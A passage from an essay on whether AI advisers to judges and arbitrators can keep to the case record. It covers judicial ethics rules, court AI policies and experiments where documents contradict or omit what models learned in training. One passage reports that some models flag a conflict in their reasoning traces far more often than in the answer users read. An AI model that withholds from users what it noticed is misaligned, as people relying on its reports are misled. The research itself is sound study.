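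Judge Hamilton, dissenting, replied that American law had never recognized such a middle category. Evidence must either go through the adversary process or meet the standard for judicial notice, and coming close to that standard is not enough. The Seventh Circuit had reversed trial judges and immigration judges who relied on facts from outside the record, and had ordered new trials when jurors did research. Now it seemed to be faulting a trial judge for not doing research: "What was forbidden is now required." He also predicted that lawyers would have to prepare for whatever the judge might find, and that losing parties would ask appeals courts to search again.

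Posner's strongest argument is about fairness. The adversary process had not tested Wolfe's statement because Rowe, who should have tested it, was a prisoner with no lawyer, expert or money. Leaving the record alone favoured whichever side could afford to add evidence to it. Posner also cited every page he used, so the defendants could respond, and he sent the case back for more evidence instead of deciding it for Rowe.

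Hamilton's best argument is that the research may have been wrong. He read the same websites differently. For patients with Rowe's diagnosis, the Mayo Clinic advised 150 milligrams twice a day and did not mention meals, which matched what Wolfe had said. Posner insisted in an appendix that the clinic advised taking over-the-counter pills before eating. The two judges were interpreting dosage instructions without a doctor to consult, despite the websites' advice to ask one.

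Hamilton seems right about the rule. If a court can use outside facts whenever it calls them less than conclusive, the rule hardly limits it. But the court did not need those facts to decide the case. Judge Rovner, who voted with Posner, thought Rowe's sworn account of his pain was enough to create a dispute with Wolfe's statement. Hamilton disagreed with that too, because a prisoner's dissatisfaction with treatment does not usually show deliberate indifference.

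The full court then split four to four on whether to rehear the case, so the panel's decision stood. According to Foley & Lardner's *Split Circuit* (2015), Posner and Rovner explained in the order denying rehearing that they were not suggesting "anything at all about the propriety of internet research".

An AI adviser would often be in Posner's position, for example when a sworn statement in the file conflicts with what it learned in training. If it silently gives the statement less weight, it does what Hamilton objected to and, unlike Posner, it cites no sources. If it tells the arbitrator that both parties should be asked about the point, it does roughly what Opinion 478 recommends for the restaurant's opening hours. That is much better, although the choice of which statements to question can itself favour one side.

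### Judges disagree about research

Judges disagree about whether they should research scientific evidence on their own. *Independent Judicial Research in the "Daubert" Age* (Cheng, 2007) surveyed state appellate judges and found that roughly equal numbers supported the practice enthusiastically, denounced it vehemently, or seemed undecided. Cheng expected a substantial number of judges to take up such research and about as many to resist it.

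Thornburg also cites a 1995 survey of 430 Pennsylvania trial judges. About half thought judges should not fill gaps left by the lawyers. The other half thought a court had a responsibility to bring out additional facts on the record when the parties fell short. The parties can respond to facts brought out on the record, such as when a judge asks a witness an extra question in open court, but not to facts a judge finds by searching in chambers.

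Judges' survey answers may differ from what they do. A 1978 study that Thornburg cites found that 40% of the citations to empirical research in one state supreme court's opinions came from the justices' own investigations. Most of these arguably concerned legislative facts, which the justices were free to research. All three studies predate chatbots, so they show only that judges were already divided when research took more effort.

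### Clerks and technical advisers

The rules for people who help judges are a closer model for an AI adviser than the rules for judges themselves. A law clerk is usually a young lawyer who researches the law, summarizes the file and drafts opinions. Under Nebraska's version of the model rule, a judge may consult such staff while making reasonable efforts "to avoid receiving factual information that is not part of the record". The judge must also decide the case personally and supervise staff so that they follow the rule. In the ABA's example of the disputed fire, a law clerk supplied summaries of articles on how to investigate fires. The committee treated this as an improper investigation, even though the judge had not searched for anything.

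If a law clerk passes on an outside fact anyway, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Rule 2.9 Ex parte communications* (2015) bars the judge from basing a decision on it without telling the parties and letting them respond. Massachusetts is stricter about staff with specialist knowledge, such as probation officers and housing specialists. Outside specialty courts, a judge may generally consult them about a case only in the presence of the parties who have chosen to appear. An AI adviser that knows a lot about construction and weather is more like the housing specialist than the law clerk.

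In a few highly technical cases, federal judges appoint a technical adviser, an expert who explains the subject to the judge in private. Unlike an expert witness, the adviser does not testify, so the parties normally cannot cross-examine them. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a trial judge had consulted an economist while calculating damages for a child injured at birth. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit accepted that judges may appoint such advisers. It said advisers may help the judge understand the evidence and think through the technical problems, but may not contribute evidence.

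The First Circuit said that in future appointments the judge should tell the parties who the adviser is, so that they can object to bias or inexperience, and should set out the adviser's task in writing or on the record. An adviser who writes no report should swear at the end that they kept to that task. In *TechSearch v. Intel* (2002), a patent dispute about microprocessors, the Federal Circuit approved similar safeguards: a fair and open procedure for choosing a neutral adviser, written limits on the adviser's duties, protection against reliance on facts from outside the record, and some disclosure of what the adviser taught the judge.

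A record-bound AI adviser should work much like this kind of technical adviser. In the rain dispute, a concrete specialist could explain to the arbitrator what an entry such as "slab surface washed out" implies, but could not report having driven past the site on March 17 and seen the crew at work. Most of the safeguards would also work for software. The arbitrator could name the model, let the parties object to it, publish its instructions and put its advice in the file. The sworn statement is harder to replace because, as Zhou and colleagues found, models' accounts of what they relied on are unreliable.

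### Does asking a model count as research?

Whether an arbitrator may ask a chatbot something depends on the question. An arbitrator who types "How much did it rain in the city that March?" is trying to fill a gap in the record, which is improper under Opinion 478's guidelines whatever the tool. The comment extending the ban to electronic information supports the same conclusion. A chatbot that answers from memory is arguably worse than a search engine here, because it may offer no source that the parties could check.

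Judges may research the law, and courts usually treat the meaning of a contract's words as a question of law. In a 2024 insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as landscaping. He disclosed this in a separate opinion, and Browning (2025) describes the episode in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*. The trampoline question comes closer to the facts of the case, but nobody disputed what the landscaper had installed.

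The most common use will probably be harder to classify. The arbitrator uploads the file and asks how many days of delay it supports. The arbitrator is not investigating in any ordinary sense, because they want nothing from outside the file. But if the model adds two days because its training data included information about a wet month, the decision still breaks the second half of Rule 2.9(C), and the arbitrator has no reason to suspect a breach.

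Official guidance on judges' use of AI mostly concerns risks other than independent research. By spring 2025, according to Browning, only two states had issued judicial ethics opinions specifically on judges' use of AI, both in October 2023. Michigan's focuses on the duty to understand the technology. West Virginia's permits judges to use AI for research but not to decide cases, and urges "extreme caution" in drafting. It also advises judges to think of AI as a law clerk. Treating AI as a clerk would mean applying the rules for clerks, so judges would have to make reasonable efforts to avoid receiving outside facts from the model.

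State courts' own policies touch on the problem without addressing it directly:

- **Utah (2023).** A judicial officer must check AI output for accuracy, for correct application of the law and for consistency with the facts of the case. An accurate rainfall figure from outside the record could pass that check. The rules also forbid sharing documents filed in a case through these tools, so a judge who follows them cannot give the model the record at all.
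- **Delaware (2024).** The policy defines generative AI as producing output "based only on the data it has already been trained on". That is not quite right for a model reading a file, but a judge who took it literally would have to treat every fact the model supplied as coming from outside the record.
- **Illinois (in force since January 2025).** Judges and their staff may use AI, must review what it produces, and remain responsible for their decisions. The policy does not require them to disclose the use, so the parties may never learn that a model advised on their case.

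In May 2024, the National Center for State Courts, which advises state judges, issued guidance that lists ex parte communications and staff supervision among the duties that AI use can affect. A working group of the New York City Bar Association recommended that judges use only tools that rely on a closed and approved set of data, such as statutes and case law. This would stop a tool from searching the open web, but a language model inside it would still have learned from a much larger body of text.

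None of the provisions Browning quotes settles whether a judge who asks a model about a disputed fact has investigated it, or what a judge should do when a model supplies an outside fact unasked. Most of the policies stress checking the output for invented material, but that check would not catch a true fact from outside the record.

### Facts already in the weights

A ban on looking things up does not cover what a model learned in training, even if the logs prove that it retrieved nothing. Human judges have the same gap on a smaller scale. Thornburg imagines a Judge Felix, who is hearing an appeal about whether a brain scan should have been admitted as evidence. She remembers a class on brain scans that she took at a conference a year earlier, with her expenses paid by an association of prosecutors. She digs out the course materials, reads further online, and finds the articles that match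 what she was taught more persuasive. A ban on research covers her reading during the appeal but not the earlier class, which shaped how she judged everything she read afterwards. A model's training resembles that class, but nobody can produce a list of what the model was taught.

A judge with personal knowledge of disputed facts is disqualified under both the model code and federal statute. In principle, the same rule could exclude any AI adviser whose training included the facts of the case. But a judge who witnessed an accident knows it and can step down, while an arbitrator usually can't find out what a commercial model was trained on. Courts have also been reluctant to disqualify judges for researching more general subjects, so the rule would not exclude a model for what it learned about concrete or about contractors in general.

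Appeals courts can also reverse a decision that rests on what a judge believed beforehand. In *Huang v. Gonzales* (2005), one of the cases Hamilton cites, an immigration judge questioned an applicant about religion based on the judge's own beliefs about that religion, then relied on the answers. The Seventh Circuit was able to reverse the decision because the questions were in the transcript. If the judge had silently marked down the applicant's credibility for the same reason, the appeals court would have had little evidence of it.

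## Experiments in which the record contradicts the model

A language model's unstated assumptions are easier to examine than a judge's, because researchers can give the model a document that contradicts something it learned and see whether its answer follows the document. They call such a contradiction a knowledge conflict.

Researchers first ask the model a question without giving it a document, to find out what answer it learned in training. They then write a document that supports a different answer, put it in the context and ask again. Suppose a model first answers that rain stopped work on a famous building site for twelve days, and the researchers then give it a diary that records five. Its second answer shows whether it took the number from the diary ("five") or from its weights ("twelve").

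Many studies summarize the results with a memorization ratio:

M = (share of learned answers) / (share of learned answers + share of answers from the document)

An adviser that reasons only from the record should score zero. The ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so a model that often gives such answers can still score well. For example, a model that gives the answer it learned in training 10% of the time, the document's answer 30% of the time and something else 60% of the time scores only 25%.

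### Swapped names and fluent documents

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made false documents by swapping names. In one passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. The model still answered "Germany" when asked whom the country fought in the First World War.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested T5, an earlier language model that they had trained further to answer questions from passages. A version trained on general questions ignored the passage and gave the answer it had learned in training up to 20% of the time, and a version trained on questions about the news did so up to 75% of the time. The first version had a memorization ratio (the share of learned answers among all responses that matched either the learned answer or the passage) of 29.5% on its own training questions, but only 1.5% on new questions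 whose answers did not appear in that training. On familiar material, the ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Training on altered documents removed most of this tendency.

The swaps also produced many answers that matched neither the original answer nor the substituted one. In one altered passage, a woman graduated from Canberra and took a master's degree at Georgia State. When asked where she went to college, the model answered Georgia State.

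Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapped names made the documents incoherent. When they showed ChatGPT a passage in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, it still answered "Washington D.C." They then had ChatGPT write new passages that argued fluently for a false answer. With such a passage as the only evidence, ChatGPT kept its learned answer in only 3.7% of cases on one set of questions and otherwise followed the document. GPT-4 kept its answer in 8.9% of cases and Google's PaLM2 in 15.8%. All three models had mostly kept their learned answers when the passages had swapped names, so the quality of the writing clearly mattered.

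### Three situations

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such results only seem to contradict each other because the experiments put models in different situations, or "regimes":

- The model sees one document and has not stated an answer of its own. What matters most is how coherent the document is.
- The learned answer is also in play, for example because the model has just given it. What matters most is how well the model knows the fact.
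- The task specifies which source to use, and this can reverse the outcome in the other two situations.

Jeripity Venkata places both older studies in the first situation. On this account, Longpre and colleagues' models kept the learned answer about 47% of the time because the documents were incoherent, and Xie and colleagues' models followed the document 96% of the time because the documents were fluent. Fluency is probably only part of the explanation. Longpre and colleagues give no such overall figure, and their models kept the learned answer most often on questions close to the models' training. Their models were also older, and they had trained them on the same kind of question they then asked.

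Jeripity Venkata's own experiments test every part of the account except coherence. They took 9,970 calls to five models and cost about $110, so an arbitration institution could afford to run something similar on its own files. The main set had 450 questions, mostly about films and other creative works, and each false document was a single sentence that stated a wrong answer. When shown only that sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%, DeepSeek V3 about 96% and Llama 4 Maverick about 85%. Some of the sentences were absurd, including one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the US senator Rand Paul. Coherence therefore seems to matter less for most of these models than it did for the older ones.

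The results changed when the false sentence came in the next turn, after a model had already answered the question on its own. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence for the best-known third of the facts, measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Model | False sentence alone | After the model has given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
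| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7 | 71.7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7 | 71.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 94.5 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0 | 43.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0 | 53.8 | 27.3 |

For the most obscure third of the facts, Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence about 95% of the time after giving their own answer. Across all five models, the odds of following it fell by 31% to 40% for each unit increase in the logarithm of page views, though the effect was weak for Gemini.

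Two features of the design make these numbers harder to interpret. The second prompt also included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the fall may not be due entirely to the models having already answered. Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so in many of the "conflicts" the document contradicted a wrong guess, which a model may easily give up.

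If the arbitrator in the rain dispute asks an assistant how wet March was and then uploads the diary into the same conversation, the context will already contain a rival answer when the model reads the record. Uploading the diary in a new conversation easily avoids this.

### Records with evidence on both sides

Most of these experiments give the model one document, but a contested record usually contains evidence for both sides. Xie and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with one passage supporting its learned answer and one against it. It chose the learned answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it saw only opposing passages. On the most popular subjects, the figure was about 80%. Even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones by two to one, GPT-4 chose the learned answer half the time.

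*Three Regimes* treats this as another case in which the learned answer influences the model's response. An earlier study, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), also found that models leaned towards the original answer when only some of the documents had been altered. One weakness of Xie and colleagues' experiment is that the model had written the supporting passage itself, and may have preferred it partly for its wording.

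This matters more for an adviser than the 96% figure does. In the rain dispute, the claim letter gives twelve days and the diary gives five. A model that learned from the news that March was wet could side with the letter, cite it accurately, and include nothing from outside the record in its answer. The news would have affected only how much weight the model gave the letter. A human arbitrator who had read the same news could do this too, but a party can at least ask the arbitrator about it.

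The order of the evidence also mattered. PaLM2 chose its learned answer 38.6% of the time when the passage supporting that answer came first and 72.2% of the time when the opposing passage did. The order made almost no difference for GPT-4. Models also tended to choose whichever answer had more passages supporting it, which would reward a party for making the same point in every submission.

### Telling the model to use only the record

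The obvious remedy is to tell the model which source to use, and no other change in Jeripity Venkata's study had as large an effect. When the five models were told to answer 100 questions "based ONLY on the following document" and to use no prior knowledge, all five followed the false sentence essentially every time. When they were told to use their own knowledge instead, with the same sentence still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 followed it 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6% and Gemini 11.8%. Llama and DeepSeek obeyed this instruction less well, following the false sentence 50.6% and 70.8% of the time.

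Sun and colleagues also told models to use only the passage, but got a much worse result on a harder task. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower on implausible passages that contradicted its beliefs than on passages that agreed with them. Among smaller models, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 65.3% on agreeing passages to 28.5% on plausible contradicting ones, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 78.8% to 47.2%.

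The difference between the tasks probably explains most of this. Jeripity Venkata's document was one sentence containing the answer, so the model only had to copy a name. Sun and colleagues' passages often required paraphrase or inference, and the model had to explain itself before choosing among four options. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to copy out the relevant sentence, contradiction did little harm, and some models did slightly better. An adviser deciding whether "pour abandoned 10:40" counts as a day of delay is doing the harder kind of task.

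Stronger wording did not reliably help. Sun and colleagues compared "try to answer based on" with "you MUST strictly and exclusively use". With the stricter wording, Mistral-7B's average score over several tasks rose from 45.7 to 49.5, but OLMo2-7B's fell from 45.2 to 30.8. Repeating the passage helped more on tasks where the model should rely on it, and there it helped at least as much as adding a written explanation of why the passage was right. The remaining mistakes tended to match the answer the context repeated most. An operator could therefore repeat the whole record, but repeating only one side's evidence could bias the answers toward that side.

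Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Adapt to Varying User Needs?*, compared three instructions:

- **Context only.** Answer from the supplied text, and say "I don't know" if it does not help.
- **Context first.** Prefer the text, but use memory if nothing in it is relevant.
- **Memory first.** Use memory, and turn to the text only when unsure.

The models received each instruction with text that agreed with their knowledge, text that contradicted it and irrelevant text. No model answered more than half of the questions correctly under all nine combinations, a strict standard, and the smallest Llama model came close to zero. With contradicting text, switching from the other two instructions to "context only" raised the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy by nearly 20% but lowered the Llama 3.1 models' accuracy by up to 10.2%. The same instruction can therefore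 help one model and hurt another, so an operator has to test it on the model they plan to use.

"Context first" is the wrong instruction for the facts of a case because it gives the record priority only where the record covers a question, and lets the model fill the gaps from memory. If the diary had no entry for March 17, a model that followed the instruction perfectly could still state that day's weather from memory. "Context only" is closer to the legal rule, provided the operator explains that ordinary background knowledge is still allowed.

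### Moons made of marshmallow

FaithEval, a benchmark that Ming and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether models stay faithful to a text even when it is absurd, as in its title's example of a moon made of marshmallows. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a set of safety tests for language models, reports that the benchmark has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. Some contexts lack the answer, some contain documents that disagree, and the counterfactual ones contradict common knowledge. In the counterfactual cases, a model gets credit only for the answer in the text. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a review and benchmark of models' false statements, models often relied on common sense instead.

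A low score on FaithEval's counterfactual questions may not mean that a model fails to keep to the record. The questions require the model to set aside general knowledge, but the legal rule excludes only outside knowledge of the case. An arbitrator would be right, for example, to reject a site diary entry dated March 32. A model that scored perfectly might accept a forged diary that no competent foreman could have written. A better test would contradict facts about particular people and events, and leave arithmetic and common sense alone.

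### Graders that override the answer key

AI developers often use a language model to mark other models' answers against an answer key. The grader resembles a record-bound adviser because it is meant to follow the key whatever its own answer would be. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the answers in the keys of four question sets with wrong ones and tested thirteen grader models.

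For each altered key, the grader marked one answer that matched the altered key and should pass, and another that matched the original key and should fail. Random guessing would score 50%, and a grader that marked from memory instead of using the altered key would score zero.

On a set of science questions with randomly chosen wrong answers in the key, Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2% and Qwen-2.5-72B from 92.7% to 35.1%. Both did worse than a coin toss, so confusion alone cannot explain the result. GPT-4o fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, but scored 77.1% when the wrong answer in the key was plausible.

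Lee and colleagues also tried altered keys that matched a grader's own mistaken belief, and accuracy barely fell. This is good evidence that the graders could follow the marking instructions and that conflict with memory caused the errors. The graders also lost less accuracy on questions about fast-changing facts, which they had probably learned less firmly.

In a stranger example from Sun and colleagues, a passage stated that most sudden tooth pain can be treated at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The question was whether one can treat a toothache without seeing a dentist, and the expected answer was yes. When a model repeated the passage's advice, GPT-4o marked it wrong because the treatments were dangerous. That objection was medically sensible, but GPT-4o had not been asked to judge whether the treatments were safe.

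Changing the prompt had mixed results. With randomly altered keys on the science questions, a more direct instruction cut GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. With plausible wrong answers, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8. When the key looked absurd, reasoning seems to have given GPT-4o more opportunity to bring in what it already knew.

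In Lee and colleagues' results, newer reasoning models appear to be much better at this task, although the paper concludes that the problem persists as models become more capable. GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points, and a version of Qwen-3-30B built to reason before answering lost 13.8 points on the science questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. But matching an answer to a one-line key requires little interpretation, and Sun and colleagues' results for GPT-5.2 show that a recent model can still go wrong when the text requires more.

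### When record and memory agree

All of these experiments depend on the record and the model's prior knowledge supporting different answers. When both support "five days", the model's answer could have come from either. Researchers usually discard such cases or use them only as a baseline, but they may be common in practice, because many records are accurate and what a model has learned about a case may well be true.

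Changing the diary's figure from five days to eight would show whether the model can follow a diary that disagrees with its memory, but not whether it relied on the diary in the original case. A model might treat its memory as corroboration and confidently answer "five" based on a smudged, undated diary that would not persuade anyone who had only the record. Changing the figure would not reveal this, because the model's memory would no longer match the diary.

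These experiments therefore mostly check the first condition of the two-part test. A high memorization ratio shows that outside knowledge affects the answers, but a ratio of zero does not rule it out.

The typical question in these experiments also differs from the questions in a dispute. "Who directed this film?" has one answer that the model learned in training and another in the document. What a model knows about a real case will more often be an impression, such as that the contractor has a reputation for padding claims. No sentence in the record directly contradicts that impression, and its effect might be a slightly harsher reading of the claim letter, not a wrong name. An experiment could test this by changing only the contractor's name in the file, though the new name would bring its own associations.

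### Models that follow false documents

An opposing worry is that a model that follows any document also follows false ones. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) use the term "context compliance" for cases where retrieved text dominates the answer even when it conflicts with what the model knows. Accuracy scores alone do not show how the text affects the answer.

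In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested how five recent models handle convincing falsehoods. They started with 150 professional-level questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept the 86 that every model could answer correctly at least 80% of the time without help, so that the documents would contradict more than a guess. They then had a model write documents supporting a wrong answer. In a multiple-choice test that also drew on two older benchmarks, the models adopted the document's answer most of the time on every question set except FaithEval's. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that anything was wrong.

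Gemini and the two open-weight models pointed out the conflict much more often in their reasoning traces than in the justification the user would read. In a second experiment, which paired the false document with a realistic task such as drafting a leaflet, the share of responses that flagged the problem fell from nearly all to about 25% as the documents became more plausible. The models therefore warned least often about the errors that were hardest for a reader to catch. Luo and colleagues did not tell the models to rely on the document, so this was the models' default behaviour.

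For a general assistant this is a serious fault, because a doctor who uploads a guideline with the wrong dose wants to be told. In a dispute, checking the evidence is mainly the other party's job, and an adviser that corrects the diary from memory repeats what the commission did in *Ohio Bell*. This is still a serious worry where one side cannot check anything, as in Rowe's case.

An adviser can rely only on the record without believing every document in it, and part of the worry comes from confusing the two. An arbitrator may find a diary unreliable because it records a stoppage at a time when delivery notes in the same file show concrete arriving. That finding uses only the record and ordinary reasoning. Advisers need to be able to compare documents in this way, and training that rewards agreement with whatever the text says could weaken that skill. The experiments can't measure it when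 they supply one document and count agreement with it as success.

The harder case is a false statement that nothing else in the record contradicts. Luo and colleagues would want the model to flag and correct it, but a correction would give the arbitrator a fact from outside the record. Opinion 478 advises judges to keep to the record and ask both parties about the point, and that is the better course here too. Luo and colleagues found that some models, mostly Gemini and Qwen, sometimes flagged a conflict and then gave the document's answer anyway. They count this as a failure, and for most users it is, but it is close to the right behaviour for an adviser that must keep to the record. It was not the usual pattern, however, because in all five models, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the learned answer.

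## Experiments in which the record is silent

Researchers can also leave the answer out of the document, so that nothing in it contradicts what the model has learned. Suppose someone removes the entry for March 17 and asks the adviser how many hours of work the crew lost that day. The adviser should reply that the record does not settle the question, a response researchers call abstention. If it instead answers "three and a half", the figure in the removed entry, the answer is suspicious even though it is correct, because the adviser could not have found it in the file.

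A gap in the record is therefore a sharper test of the second condition for a record-bound adviser, which is that outside knowledge of the case must not change the answer. The test still can't show what effect the model's memory has on the answer when the entry is present.

### The same question with and without the answer

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark of such gaps. Earlier benchmarks, such as FaithEval, used different questions for the answerable and unanswerable cases, so the questions could explain a difference in scores. PFaithBench uses each question twice, once with a sufficient context that contains the answer and once with an insufficient context, which is nearly the same text without the key information.

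One passage, mostly about Supreme Court cases on private schools, mentions that compulsory education began in Massachusetts in 1852. The question is when Massachusetts first required children to go to school. The insufficient version of the passage still mentions the beginnings of compulsory education but omits the state and the year.

The benchmark has 3,344 pairs:

- **Multi-step questions (1,000).** The answer requires facts from several passages. The researchers replaced one of the necessary passages with an irrelevant one.
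- **Single-passage questions (762).** A language model rewrote the passage to take out the answer.
- **True passages (791).** These come from an older set of questions about knowledge conflicts, and the model rewrote them in the same way.
- **False passages (791).** These contradict the real world, for example by giving the singer Camila Cabello's native language as Catalan. The insufficient version leaves the false statement out.

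Two postgraduate students checked the rewritten passages and kept only those that no longer supported an answer. The prompt told models to answer only from the context, reasoning step by step if the context was sufficient, and otherwise to say "I don't know" and not guess. Another language model then sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

Zhang and colleagues tested 27 distinct open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Twelve of the models have a built-in reasoning mode that writes a longer trace before the answer. The researchers ran these twelve with the mode on and off, which brings their count to 39 models.

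### Ten pairs, scored by hand

Write y⁺ for a model's response to the sufficient context and y⁻ for its response to the insufficient one. The main scores are:

- over-answering = P(y⁻ is any answer, correct or wrong)
- over-abstention = P(y⁺ is an abstention)
- leakage = P(y⁻ is the correct answer)

In a hypothetical test, an arbitrator's staff ask an adviser ten questions about the rain dispute, first with the full file and then with the relevant entry removed.

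| Pairs | Full file | Entry removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Correct | Abstains |
| 4 | Wrong | Abstains |
| 5 | Abstains | Abstains |
| 6, 7 | Correct | Correct |
| 8, 9, 10 | Correct | Wrong |

The adviser answered five of the ten questions after the entry was removed, so over-answering is 50%. It abstained on one question when it had the full file, so over-abstention is 10%. Two of its five unsupported answers were correct, so leakage is two in ten, or 20%.

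The adviser answered correctly on 80% of the full files and abstained on half of the files with gaps, but it did both in only 30% of the pairs (pairs 1 to 3). In pair 5 it abstained both with the full file and with the entry missing, so it was not responding to the gap.

### Most models answer anyway

Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 over-answer more than they over-abstain, though the averages in their own table put the count at 34. The table below shows some of the results, in percent.

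| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both halves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.6 | 7.7 | 49.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.0 | 7.5 | 57.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 12.2 | 48.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning mode off | 27.9 | 6.4 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, reasoning mode on | 56.6 | 2.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mode off | 32.1 | 5.6 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning mode on | 17.3 | 8.6 | 64.4 |

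Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning mode on had the best result but still mishandled more than a third of the pairs. Olmo-3-7B rarely answered when the text lacked the answer, but it refused nearly half of the questions it could have answered from the text.

Switching on the reasoning mode usually made over-answering worse. It rose in ten of the twelve models, and in the two smallest Qwen3 models it went from about 48% to about 84%. Qwen3.5-2B hardly changed, and only Qwen3.5-9B improved clearly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is a common kind of training that rewards correct answers and treats an appropriate abstention as a mistake. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that *AbstentionBench* (2025), which covers twenty datasets, found a similar effect, with training models to reason reducing abstention by 24% on average. It is unclear why Qwen3.5-9B improved,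 but its result shows that longer reasoning does not always lead to more unsupported answers.

Every model leaked to some degree. Average leakage by model family ranged from 5.8% for Olmo to 14.7% for Llama and for Qwen3 with reasoning mode on. Within most families, leakage grew with model size, which fits Li's finding that bigger models retain more rare facts. An arbitrator who buys a larger model may therefore get one that reads better but has also retained more facts about the case from outside the record.

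Zhang and colleagues say that over-answering is closely associated with leakage, but their figures support this only in part. In every family, most of the unsupported answers were wrong. Of the questions with insufficient contexts, the Llama models answered 36.4% and got only 14.7% right. In the Qwen3.5 family, the reasoning mode raised over-answering from 35.3% to 46.6% while leakage fell from 8.8% to 6.9%, so the additional answers can't have been mainly correct recollections. Removing the model's knowledge of the case would therefore be a poor remedy for invented answers.

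### Does a correct answer prove leakage?

A model can also give the right answer by luck. A model that guesses on every yes/no question will be right about half the time, so PFaithBench would record about 50% leakage even if the model had no relevant knowledge. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined correct answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave without enough evidence. The models were allowed to use knowledge from outside the context, and they answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

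Joren and colleagues found eight kinds of explanation for correct answers that models gave when the text was insufficient. In some cases the question offered only two options, or the model guessed which meaning of an ambiguous question the examiner had in mind. In others the text supplied part of a chain of facts and the model supplied the rest. Sometimes the grader had made a mistake. Joren and colleagues believe knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers, but some correct answers remained even after they excluded the questions a model could answer with no text.

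A model may also infer the missing answer from the rest of the passage. When the sentence about Cabello's native language was missing, Llama-3.3-70B noted that the passage gave her birthplace as Havana and concluded that she probably spoke Spanish. Zhang and colleagues present this as a typical leak. In legal terms it looks more like an ordinary inference, because the birthplace is in the record and the language of Cuba is general knowledge. An arbitrator deciding what was more likely than not could reasonably find the same. A model that gave the same answer because it had read interviews with her would be leaking, but it would get the same score.

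The leakage score does not count this answer, "Spanish", because the reference answer for that pair is the false one, Catalan. A model can hardly ever recall an answer that someone made up, so the score shows almost no leakage on pairs with false passages. One Llama model that the researchers had trained until it almost never abstained gave the reference answer for 30% of the gaps in true passages, but for under 2% of the gaps in false ones. Without the false passages, the family averages would probably be about a third higher. The score also misses false memories, even though a model that repeats an inaccurate press report about the contractor has used outside information just as much as one that repeats an accurate report.

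To tell recall from luck, researchers need to know how often a model is right about things it cannot have learned. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, measured this for the computer game Minecraft. They wrote 300 questions about features that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025, and had 27 models answer them without any documents. Model families averaged between 7.6% and 19.8% correct. GPT-OSS-120B scored highest, although its training data ended before any of the new pages existed. Thakur and colleagues conclude that it guessed from the game's older rules, much as a player might assume that new copper tools work like iron ones.

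PFaithBench's averages for each model family, 5.8% to 14.7%, are no higher than this, so they could in principle be luck. But the models abstained more often on PFaithBench, so it is fairer to compare only the questions they answered. Llama models got about 40% of their unsupported answers right on PFaithBench, while Llama 3.3 got 15% of its attempts at the new Minecraft questions right. The Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families also did better on PFaithBench by this measure. Memory is a likely reason, though not the only one, because PFaithBench's multi-step questions include comparisons between two options and its passages still contain clues.

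A proper measure would subtract the luck:

leakage beyond guessing = P(correct | the model could have learned the fact) − P(correct | it could not)

Earlier researchers used the same kind of subtraction to measure whether a model had memorized a document. It requires two sets of equally guessable questions, and PFaithBench has only one. An arbitration institution could get part of the benefit by choosing questions whose answers are hard to guess. "Did rain stop work on March 17?" is nearly useless as a test, because a random guess would be right half the time. If the institution instead asks for the month's rainfall in millimetres and there are 200 plausible values, a random guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right.

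### Facts that models assume without saying so

In legal work, the file usually contains a story with something missing, rather than a blank where a single fact should be, and a model can fill the gap without detecting it. Most legal benchmarks can't reveal this because, as *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) points out, they nearly always include the correct answer among the choices.

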